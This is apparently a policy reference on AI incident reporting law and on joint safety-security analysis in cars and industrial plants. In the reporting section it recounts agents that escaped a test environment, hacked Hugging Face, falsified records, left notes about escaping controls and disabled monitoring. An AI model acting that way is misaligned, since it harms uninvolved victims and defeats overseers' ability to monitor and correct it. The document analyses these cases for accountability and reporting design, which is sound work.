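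In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They had read the internal version, and the examples Anthropic had withheld from the public one lowered their opinion of the company's monitoring. Someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view, even if every sentence in it was true.

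The terms of that review gave the reviewers little formal independence. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it would open up further by giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over METR's risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). This answers part of Gyges's objection about access and publication, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

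Evaluators gained more access, but the public did not see more of the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers", a concern about competitors rather than attackers or lawsuits. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

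## Who must be told about an AI incident, and on which model were the rules built?

The law requires AI developers to report very few incidents. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require some reports, but OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered most of the public information about their models' break-ins in 2026. The laws most resemble breach notification rules, under which a company that loses people's data must tell the authorities and may face a penalty. Several voluntary proposals instead copy aviation's confidential reporting system. The choice matters because developers are often the only ones who can find these incidents, and they have less reason to look if regulators will use the findings against them.

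### Four choices in any reporting scheme

The designers of a reporting scheme must decide what triggers a report, who receives it, whether it stays confidential and whether anyone can use it as grounds for punishment. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compare schemes in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They sort the schemes by seven features, but the four choices above account for most of the difference between aviation's confidential reports and breach notification.

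| | Aviation's confidential reports | Breach notification |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A mistake, a hazard or a near miss | An outsider obtains personal data |
| Recipient | NASA, which has no power over pilots | The people affected, and often the state's attorney general |
| Confidential? | Yes, NASA removes the names | Usually not |
| Can it lead to punishment? | Generally not | Yes |

Wei and Heim found few reporting schemes that try both to learn from failures and to hold companies responsible for them, because the two goals usually call for opposite choices. Fear of a fine discourages people from reporting, while anonymity makes it hard to follow up a report. An industry that wants both learning and accountability may need two schemes.

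There is some evidence that breach notification achieves its goal. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general, possibly because companies took more care. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by about 13%.

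The argument for aviation's broader trigger is that most failures do no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a rule that covered only major harm would have missed more than 99% of them. But other industries have struggled to copy aviation. American railways set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because these companies compete fiercely and have almost no unions. In aviation, unions help to run some of the other reporting programmes.

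### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that all three laws define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
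- A catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A spy who copied a model's weights and hurt nobody would therefore not have caused a reportable incident. By contrast, breach laws in many states require a company to report stolen customer records even if nobody has misused them. The AI laws took compulsory reports and penalties from breach laws, but their threshold looks more like that of the rules requiring hospitals and airlines to report deaths and serious accidents.

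Under the EU's AI Act, an incident must also result in harm to count, but the threshold is lower. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide, the death might qualify under the EU's definition but would probably fit none of the American categories.

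Under the EU AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, report incidents to national regulators. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office.

| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California, SB 53 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
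| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU, high-risk systems | Death | 10 days |
| EU, high-risk systems | Most other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |

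A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, makes the last deadline more precise. For example, it allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

SB 53 also borrows a little from aviation. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which responds to disasters and does not regulate AI developers. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the office will publish anonymised summaries. But the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report. A report must state only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena think this is far too little information to learn from.

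### Did the state laws cover the July intrusion?

Shortly after OpenAI's first announcement, Arnold and Llerena argued that the company might have had no duty to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The first three categories of reportable incident don't apply, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. The fourth applies only if three conditions all hold.

The model must first have deceived its own developer to defeat controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and tried to get stolen answers, which looks deceptive. Arnold and Llerena reply that the agents may simply have used every means they had to solve the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Outside investigators later found that agents had falsified some records, which strengthens the case for deception. But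 an agent may falsify a record to get a better score, without intending to defeat monitoring.

The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing hacking ability, but on set tasks in an environment it believed was closed. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met because OpenAI had not designed the test to produce an attack on a real company. A developer's lawyer could answer that a hacking test with the safeguards turned off is designed to elicit hacking, whatever the target.

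The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that better hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most capability improvements, and this intrusion fell far short of causing mass casualties. However, SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and the agents carried out that kind of attack, though on a much smaller scale.

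A test with several conditions is harder to meet than it looks. If a company's lawyer put the chances that the three conditions hold at 70%, 80% and 30%, and treated them as independent, the chance that the company had to report would be

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 17%.

Companies have exploited vague disclosure duties. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers avoided giving documents to the American road-safety regulator by denying that problems were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the same problems the regulator had identified.

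Arnold and Llerena have a more basic objection. Under the law, a company must determine whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has grown, before it knows whether to report, but it often can't tell until someone has investigated. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or show that safeguards failed. A company could send a brief notice first and the details once it had dealt with the emergency. Officials could adjust the list of reportable events and demand further information.

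That seems a better design, but "unexpected" could also cover thousands of trivial oddities in training, so the rule would need examples to be workable. The existing definition may also catch more than it did in July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says the state's lawsuit cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is much closer to the fourth category, though the catastrophic-risk condition would still be in dispute.

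### One form for accidents and attacks

A developer that operates worldwide may have to report the same event to several authorities in several formats. American cybersecurity already has at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, according to Wei and Heim. The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents gives governments and databases a shared set of fields for comparing events as different as an injury by a robot and a violation of someone's rights. The standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering building on it.

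An essay on the OECD's AI website, *safety and security are not the same*, argues that the framework leaves out how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, how widely attackers know about it, and which other products share the faulty component. Security responders need these facts to judge whether to publish a warning or keep quiet until there is a fix.

*safety and security are not the same* gives the example of a facial-recognition camera. If the camera fails to recognise people with certain features, a report should describe the harm to them. But if burglars can alter their faces so that it doesn't detect them, responders also need to know how hard that is to do and how many homes have the same camera. The essay proposes either explicitly leaving security incidents out of the framework or adding fields that people fill in only for attacks. It advises against requiring attack details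 for every incident, because those details would bury the important facts in a report about, say, human rights.

Extra fields seem the better choice, because people often don't know at first which kind of incident they have. The essay acknowledges this and calls for a clear way to turn a safety report into a security report. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that security reports also need a way to become safety reports. On 16 July Hugging Face could only have described an attack by unknown agents, and OpenAI provided the facts about the test and the models' training later.

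### Where developers can report voluntarily

The AI Incident Database publishes reports that members of the public submit and its editors accept. One entry records that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa recommended a dangerous TikTok challenge to a ten-year-old girl. That is enough to warn parents, but an engineer would also want to know where Alexa found the challenge and why no filter stopped it.

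Wei and Heim note that such databases often lack this kind of detail, and that most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society. They contrast this database with an American directory of dam failures, which draws on federal programmes, professional bodies and the engineers who work on dams. The AI database can show what kinds of harm occur, but it can't provide technical lessons that developers keep to themselves.

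The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (August 2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which would collect companies' confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, warn the organisations affected and look for controls that fail repeatedly. It could then publish tests and detection rules for everyone to use. The proposal cites NASA's scheme as a precedent and rules out blame and enforcement. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped draft it, but the announcement does not name OpenAI or Anthropic among them.

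SAFE would lack the legal protection that helps pilots trust NASA. It would operate within existing legal obligations, so it couldn't promise developers that no court or attorney general would obtain their reports. Without a change in the law, companies might send SAFE only the incidents that their lawyers consider harmless.

METR wants deeper investigations of fewer events. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* describes a proposal under which companies would log every case in which an agent acted against its users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst cases. METR had already documented 44 cases of such misbehaviour in a May 2026 report. Investigators would try to determine whether the agents deceived anyone or colluded, whether a particular stage of training had encouraged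 the behaviour, and whether the planned fix would remove the cause.

METR wants investigators to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour, rather than rely on a company's account. They might also retrain a model without part of the data to see whether its behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

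The proposal covers models better than it covers managers. Its main questions are about an agent's "motives" and how training produced them, while the National Transportation Safety Board would also ask why people let the test continue. Unlike a government investigator, METR also can't compel anyone to take part.

Governments have so far asked developers mainly for promises. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company that expects a subpoena will probably word such alerts very carefully.

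### When a disclosure becomes evidence

State officials responded quickly to the summer's disclosures. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes an agent had left for itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A coalition of states demanded in a letter that OpenAI stop such tests until it could show it could run them safely. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 24 August to find out whether OpenAI had broken consumer-protection law (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), and California served its own at the end of September.

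California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It is seeking penalties, a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and any profits from the practices it considers dangerous. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of trouble in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI had itself described such warnings in its August report. Boone reports that the complaint also refers to OpenAI research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published.

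The European Commission has moved more slowly. In October its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had opened no formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing.

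### Protect the report or punish the failure?

Anthropic's experience is the best argument for protecting companies that report. OpenAI could hardly have kept its agents' intrusion secret, because Hugging Face had already announced it. Anthropic found break-ins by searching old test records, and the victims it reached had not noticed them. Without that search, the break-ins might never have been discovered, and Brussels would not have questioned the company about them.

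A simple inequality describes the incentive. If V is what a company expects to lose by volunteering an incident, H what it would lose if someone caught it hiding the incident, and d the chance of being caught, then volunteering is cheaper only when

V < d × H.

Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company $5 million in legal fees and penalties, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it otherwise. The penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $50 million to make disclosure cheaper on average. SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a failure to report is much too small by itself, although a company caught hiding an incident would also face lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The law could protect reports or punish concealment more severely, but neither change gives a company much reason to search its records, because a company that never looks has no known incidents to hide. The law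 would also have to require companies to search for incidents.

Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny. They suggest, among other remedies, letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports, so that officials can learn about problems without punishing whoever found them. Legal protection can also make people more willing to report. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports as evidence.

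The first argument for enforcement is that these incidents had victims. Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and sharing lessons confidentially within the industry doesn't compensate them. Voluntary reporting also lets a company choose what to disclose. OpenAI published a great deal about its agents but left out the reasoning of the staff who let the test continue, and a subpoena may be the only way to get it. And if early confession brought immunity, a careless developer could rely on reporting to avoid punishment.

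Aviation does not offer that kind of immunity either, since its protection excludes accidents and crimes. A similar rule for AI would have protected a report of the first warning signs in May, but it would not have shielded the company from an investigation after the same kind of behaviour led to an attack on someone else in July. That limit seems right, because it rewards the early report, which could still have prevented harm.

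It would also need to protect the employees who make those reports. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research during their review of the July intrusion. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules. Outsiders can't tell whether that is fair without knowing what the three shared, but other employees who deal with evaluators will probably be more cautious now.

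## Can accidents and attacks be analysed together, as in cars and industrial plants?

Engineers can analyse accidents and attacks together, and doing so reveals dangers that separate analyses miss. Rating both on one risk scale is harder, because the likelihood of an attack changes whenever attackers learn something new. Methods for joint analysis have also had little testing, mostly in small case studies by the people who proposed them.

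Makers of cars and industrial plants had to try analysing accidents and attacks together because intruders can now reach the equipment that protects people. In *Safety and Security Co-Engineering and Argumentation Framework*, Martin, Bramberger and colleagues cite the 2015 Jeep takeover, which exposed the brakes to attackers, and conclude that designers must consider security from the start. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant got into the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. Their software, later named Triton, apparently triggered a shutdown by accident, and investigators then found it. If nobody had noticed, the intruders could have disabled the plant's last automatic protection while a dangerous fault developed.

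Regulators now require car makers to deal with both accidents and attacks. UN Regulation 155, which the European Union has adopted, sets cybersecurity requirements for approving new types of vehicle (Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues, 2024, in *TOMSAC*).

### Two sensors and one flaw

Automatic emergency braking detects obstacles with sensors such as a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and stops the car if the driver doesn't react. A needless emergency stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a car maker therefore lets the system brake only when the camera and the lidar both report an obstacle, and each has a 0.001 probability of reporting one that isn't there. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail together is

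0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

Now suppose both sensors use the same communication software, and a vulnerability in it lets an intruder feed them false data. If the probability that someone exploits it is 0.0001, the probability of a joint failure rises to about

0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.000101,

which is roughly 100 times the original estimate. The second sensor offers no protection against this attack.

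A faulty power supply can accidentally disable two devices at once. Safety engineers call this common-cause failure, and they can often use maintenance records to estimate how many failures will affect both devices. Those records are little help with a vulnerability that nobody has found yet. An attacker can also choose when to cause the failure, for example when a lorry is close behind the car.

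Separate safety and security teams could each work carefully and still miss this danger. The safety team relies on the sensors being independent but doesn't look for intruders. The security team may find the vulnerability but rate it as minor, because the sensors hold no confidential data and nobody has told the team that each sensor is used to check the other.

*Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems*, by Fockel, Schubert and colleagues at Fraunhofer and BMW, presents a case study with a similar structure. The system in the study drives a car on motorways and must detect when the car is about to leave one. It calculates the car's position twice, from GPS and from the car's own sensors, and rejects the results if they differ too much. An attacker who tampers only with the GPS data should therefore fail. But the system also uses a map from the cloud to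 determine which positions are on a motorway, and comparing the two positions does not verify the map.

### Braking under the two car standards

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity, from S0 to S3, is how badly people could be hurt.
- Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
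- Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm.

The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), and higher levels require more rigorous design and testing. If no rating is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the ratings. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest level. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

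Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, rate needless braking at high speed as severity 2 and controllability 3. An exposure of 4 seems reasonable because motorway driving is common, and the total would then be 9, or ASIL C. Amorim, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Pattern Approach for Safety and Security Co-engineering in the Automotive Domain*, also reach ASIL C for a battery that may overcharge and explode, but from a different combination of ratings, with severity 3, exposure 4 and controllability 2.

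ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers attacks on cars. Engineers rate an attack's impact on safety, finances, privacy and the car's operation, and then rate its feasibility. Li and colleagues consider an attacker who connects to the car's Wi-Fi, breaks into the unit that handles the car's outside communications, and sends a forged command to the brakes. They score the attack as follows.

| Factor | Rating | Points |
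|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a week | 1 |
| Knowledge of the system | Sensitive, not available publicly | 7 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Opportunity | Easy, but the attacker must be near the car | 1 |
| Equipment | A laptop | 0 |

More points mean a harder attack. The total of 15 puts this one at grade 3 on a feasibility scale where 5 is easiest.

Li and colleagues then combine the two analyses by looking up severity, controllability and attack feasibility in a single table, which gives a risk level of 6. That corresponds to ASIL C and to a security risk of 4 out of 5. The calculation leaves out exposure, which makes sense for attacks because an attacker can wait until the car is on a motorway.

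The result is less stable than an ordinary safety rating. If someone publishes the details of the communication unit, the 7 points for knowledge drop to 0 and the total falls to 8. The attack becomes grade 5, and under the same table the risk is beyond what is normally acceptable, although nothing in the car has changed. A small difference in judgement can also change the result. A high-speed collision can kill people, so another team might choose severity 3, which would raise the result to ASIL D. Li and colleagues accept that teams will differ and offer the table only as a reference. It can help a company decide what to fix first, but it doesn't predict how often attacks will happen.

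The joint analysis is more useful for finding conflicts. Braking software has to act quickly, but encrypting messages and checking who sent them delays it. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* identifies six conflicts between security measures and limits on delay. At 120 kilometres an hour a car travels about 33 metres a second, so a 10-millisecond check adds about 33 centimetres to the stopping distance, and a 100-millisecond check adds more than 3 metres. The safety and security teams have to agree on how much delay is acceptable before either can finish its design.

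### Adding attacks to familiar methods

Some methods add security to an analysis that safety engineers already use, so companies don't have to start again. SAHARA, or Security-Aware Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment, extends the hazard analysis in ISO 26262. Participants list possible attacks and rate each by the resources and know-how it requires and how critical the result would be. An attack gets a higher security level if it is easy or its consequences are serious. Attacks that could endanger life then go into the hazard analysis, where engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability as usual.

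This matters for an attack on the brakes that only a well-equipped expert could carry out. Its security level may be low because so few people could do it, but it still reaches the safety engineers because someone could die. However, Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, point out that bringing both groups together takes a lot of time, and that the method depends on everyone in the room being competent for the task.

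Failure Modes, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA) extends the part-by-part examination of failures described at the start of this reference to include weaknesses an attacker could use and the attacks that would exploit them. For needless braking, part of the analysis might look like this.

| Part | What goes wrong | Cause | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Reports a nonexistent obstacle | Damaged light detector | Failure |
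| Lidar | Reports a nonexistent obstacle | Someone sends it false laser echoes | Attack |
| Brake controller | Brakes without need | Corrupted memory | Failure |
| Brake controller | Brakes without need | It obeys a forged command | Attack |

Safety engineers can see from this table that a better detector won't prevent false echoes. But the analysis examines one part at a time, so it can miss dangers that involve more than one part. The vulnerability shared by the camera and the lidar would appear only if someone compared their rows. Yu, Wagner and Luo make this criticism of both SAHARA and FMVEA in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020).

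### Working back from the loss

STPA-Sec avoids starting with a list of parts. It adapts systems-theoretic process analysis, a safety method that treats accidents as failures of control, and its main steps for the braking example are:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as injury in a collision.
2. Describe the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car too close to other vehicles.
3. Draw who or what controls the car, including the driver, the braking software, the brakes and the sensors that report back.
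4. List the unsafe control actions. The software might fail to brake when it should, brake when it shouldn't, brake too early or too late, or brake for too long or too short a time.
5. Look for the causes of each action, whether accidental or deliberate, and design controls against them.

This analysis includes the driver. In one scenario, Li and colleagues describe a driver who doesn't brake because the dashboard shows that the assistance system is working when it has failed. Either a malfunction or an intruder could cause the wrong display.

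Yu and colleagues compare this way of working to strengthening a castle's walls without worrying about who the enemy is. Martin and colleagues show how it can help, using a car's battery as an example. They started with an unsafe control action, a request for too much charging power, and looked for reasons someone might cause it. The owner might modify the car to charge faster and not care about wearing out a leased battery, or a repair firm might fit cheap sensors and alter the software to accept them. A safety analysis on its own would have looked for faults in the electronics. A security analysis on its own would have focused on protecting data and keeping systems available, without showing which problems could start a fire.

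But STPA-Sec handles confidentiality poorly. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Schmittner, Ma and Puschner, which found that the method gave too little guidance on deliberate causes, left out data exchanges not directly connected to control, and could not cover properties such as confidentiality. An intruder can copy a car's location history without causing an unsafe command, so analysts who study only unsafe commands can miss the theft. Li and colleagues seem to have this problem too. They list the leak of sensitive data as a loss to prevent, but they focus their search for causes on unsafe control actions because they expect these to include the security problems.

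Yu and colleagues propose following the data instead of the commands. They analysed a car's smartphone key with both the original method and their own, and report that theirs found more problems involving information. They tested their own method on only one system, but the result is plausible because following the data leads analysts to every place where someone could read or alter it.

### Trees that contain both kinds of event

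Engineers can also draw failures and attacks in one diagram, called an attack-fault tree. The unwanted event is at the top, and its causes branch out below. An OR gate means any one of the causes is enough, while an AND gate means all of them must happen.

For a car that requires its camera and lidar to agree before braking, needless braking is the top event, and below it is an OR gate with three branches: someone sends the brakes a forged command, someone exploits the sensors' shared software, or the camera and the lidar each report a false obstacle for separate reasons. The third branch has an AND gate because both sensors must be wrong. Under that gate, each sensor has an OR gate because either a fault or an attack could mislead it.

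The tree yields minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident. "Shared software exploited" is a set by itself, which shows that the two sensors are not independent. Another set combines a camera fault with false laser echoes, which neither team would be likely to look for on its own.

Calculating probabilities is harder because fault trees and attack trees treat an OR gate differently, as *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) explains. Suppose two independent faults have probabilities of 10% and 20%. The probability that at least one occurs is 10% + 20% − 2% = 28%. If two attacks have those chances of success, analysts usually assume that the attacker picks the better one, so the result is 20%. A combined tree needs a rule for gates with both kinds of event beneath them. Some versions treat an attack like any other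 failure. That lets engineers keep their existing software, but Kolb and colleagues point out that the engineers then can't study how a safety measure affects security, or the reverse.

### Shutdown systems, doors and valves

Industrial plants use a different pair of standards. Under IEC 61508, engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For example, a level 3 shutdown function that is rarely needed must fail, on average, less than once in every 1,000 demands. Under IEC 62443, they divide the plant's control systems into zones and control the connections between them. Each zone also gets a security level from 1 to 4 based on the threat it must withstand, from casual or accidental misuse at level 1 to skilled attackers with extensive resources at level 4. The two scales are unrelated, so a shutdown system with safety level 3 could be in a zone with security level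 1.

Both standards come from the International Electrotechnical Commission. In the technical report TR 63069, IEC (2019) gives guidance on using them together while keeping the two analyses separate. Security staff first create a protected environment for the safety equipment, and safety engineers work within it. Neither group's measures should weaken the other's. The edition of the report listed by IEC (2020) has about five pages on common terms that the two fields define differently.

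This division of work lets safety engineers do their job without becoming experts on intruders, but only as long as the protection holds. The intruders at the Saudi plant had reached the safety controllers. Safety engineers therefore still need to know what would happen if the protection failed, and security staff need to tell them when it fails.

Safety engineers and security practitioners sometimes want opposite things. Kolb and colleagues use the example of a door. If it is locked during a fire, people inside may die, but if it is unlocked, a burglar can walk in. If an electric lock opens during a fire alarm, a burglar can get in by setting off the alarm. Most buildings avoid the conflict by keeping the door locked from the outside while letting people inside open it at any time by pushing a bar. This works because the building's safety depends on people being able to get out, and its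 security depends on keeping people from getting in.

Safety and security can be harder to reconcile for a valve that relieves dangerous pressure in a gas tank. Suppose an electric signal controls the valve. If the signal fails, a safety engineer wants the valve to open, because the tank could otherwise explode. A security practitioner worries that an intruder could cut the signal to release gas near people's homes.

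Suppose a dangerous rise in pressure coincides with a lost signal once every 10,000 years, and an explosion would cost $500 million. A valve that fails closed then costs an average of $50,000 a year. If an intruder cuts the signal once every 100 years and each release of gas costs $2 million, a valve that fails open costs an average of $20,000 a year. Failing open costs less unless intruders cut the signal more often than once every 40 years.

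That frequency can change, however, because intruders who learn that cutting the signal releases gas have more reason to cut it. A valve that fails closed is also vulnerable, because an intruder who controls the plant could cut the signal and raise the pressure. The best solution is to avoid the choice by using a spring-loaded valve that opens under the pressure itself, so it needs no signal and can't receive a forged one. Piping the gas to a flare, where it burns off, also makes an unnecessary release less harmful. A team that considered only accidents or only attacks would have little reason to pay for both changes.

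### One analysis or two teams that meet

A company can have everyone work on one combined analysis, or keep two teams that exchange results at set points. The car standards lean towards the second approach. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues note that ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 both require companies to set up communication between safety and security, but give little guidance on how to do it.

Johnson and Kelly argue against fully merging safety and security. The two professions disagree about openness, how to measure risk and what counts as harm. A single measure of risk also discards information about uncertainty. Security teams are often much smaller than safety teams, so their members may not have time for all the joint meetings. New security patches can also appear faster than a company can repeat a combined analysis of the whole system.

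Their alternative is the Safety-Security Assurance Framework. Each team keeps its own methods and builds its own argument that the system is acceptable. The teams share a vocabulary and link their documents, so that when one team makes a change, the other can see which parts of its own work to review. For example, if the security team records a new vulnerability in the car's communication unit and it is linked to the hazard of needless braking, the safety team checks whether its analysis of that hazard still holds. The framework also has steps for restricting what the teams share.

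Sabaliauskaite and colleagues give a more detailed timetable for the early design of a car. The teams meet first to agree on responsibilities, again after setting their goals, and a third time after choosing their measures. They compare goals in a table, marking an O where one helps another and an X where the two conflict. In the braking example, "check the sender of every brake command" would get an O beside "never brake without an obstacle" and an X beside "brake in time". The teams would then have to find a faster check or allow for the extra stopping distance.

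Amorim and colleagues have safety engineers choose their measures first and security engineers look for weaknesses in the result. Each group then checks the other's changes until neither needs to make more. Starting with safety suits a car's brakes, but security engineers then see the design only when it is almost finished and a basic change may be expensive.

Exchanges can also continue through testing. In *Synchronisation of an Automotive Multi-Concern Development Process*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues propose eight points of contact, four during design and four during verification. They also include a third standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken, such as when a camera can't recognise an unusual object. They say they can't tell whether eight points are enough without a thorough evaluation, and suggest comparing their process with a looser one and a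 fully merged one.

### What surveys and case studies have found

No such comparison seems to have settled the matter. A 2020 survey by Kavallieratos and colleagues, which Sabaliauskaite and colleagues summarise, examined 68 methods for combining safety and security. Of these, 37 analysed safety and security in two connected processes and 31 used a single process. Only 20 drew on relevant standards, and 41 had no supporting software. 49 did not address how to resolve conflicts between safety and security, although such conflicts are one of the main reasons to combine the analyses.

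Kolb and colleagues looked more closely at 14 methods that use formal models and found that researchers had mostly combined existing safety and security techniques, without adding a way to represent how safety and security affect each other or to measure the trade-off. The methods had case studies on pipelines, cruise control and a chemical plant, among others, but Sabaliauskaite and colleagues note that there are no large ones. These studies can show that a method finds plausible dangers, but not that companies using it have fewer accidents or break-ins.

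Practitioners haven't widely adopted methods for analysing safety and security together. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of the European car industry by Huber and colleagues, in which most organisations did not actively consider how safety and security requirements affect each other. The organisations generally understood that the two fields differ, but had more trouble with complexity, keeping track of changes and finding enough people. Fockel and colleagues report that companies apply safety and security methods separately, and that combining the results is mostly slow manual work.

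The survey was exploratory and predates ISO/SAE 21434, so practice may have improved. But *A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles* (2025) still finds that most current methods treat malfunctions, the limits of working equipment and cyberattacks separately.

### Would this work for AI models?

Car and plant engineers can usually list a system's parts, measure how often many of them fail, and state what the system must do. AI developers can do the same for much of the software around a model, but not for the model itself.

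A brake controller has a known job, but a language model's weights don't divide neatly into parts that handle bookings and parts that handle refunds. Engineers using FMVEA would therefore have little to list inside the model. The method would work better on the components around it. At the car-rental firm, engineers could list the booking agent's access token, the database and the backups, and ask how each could fail or help an attacker.

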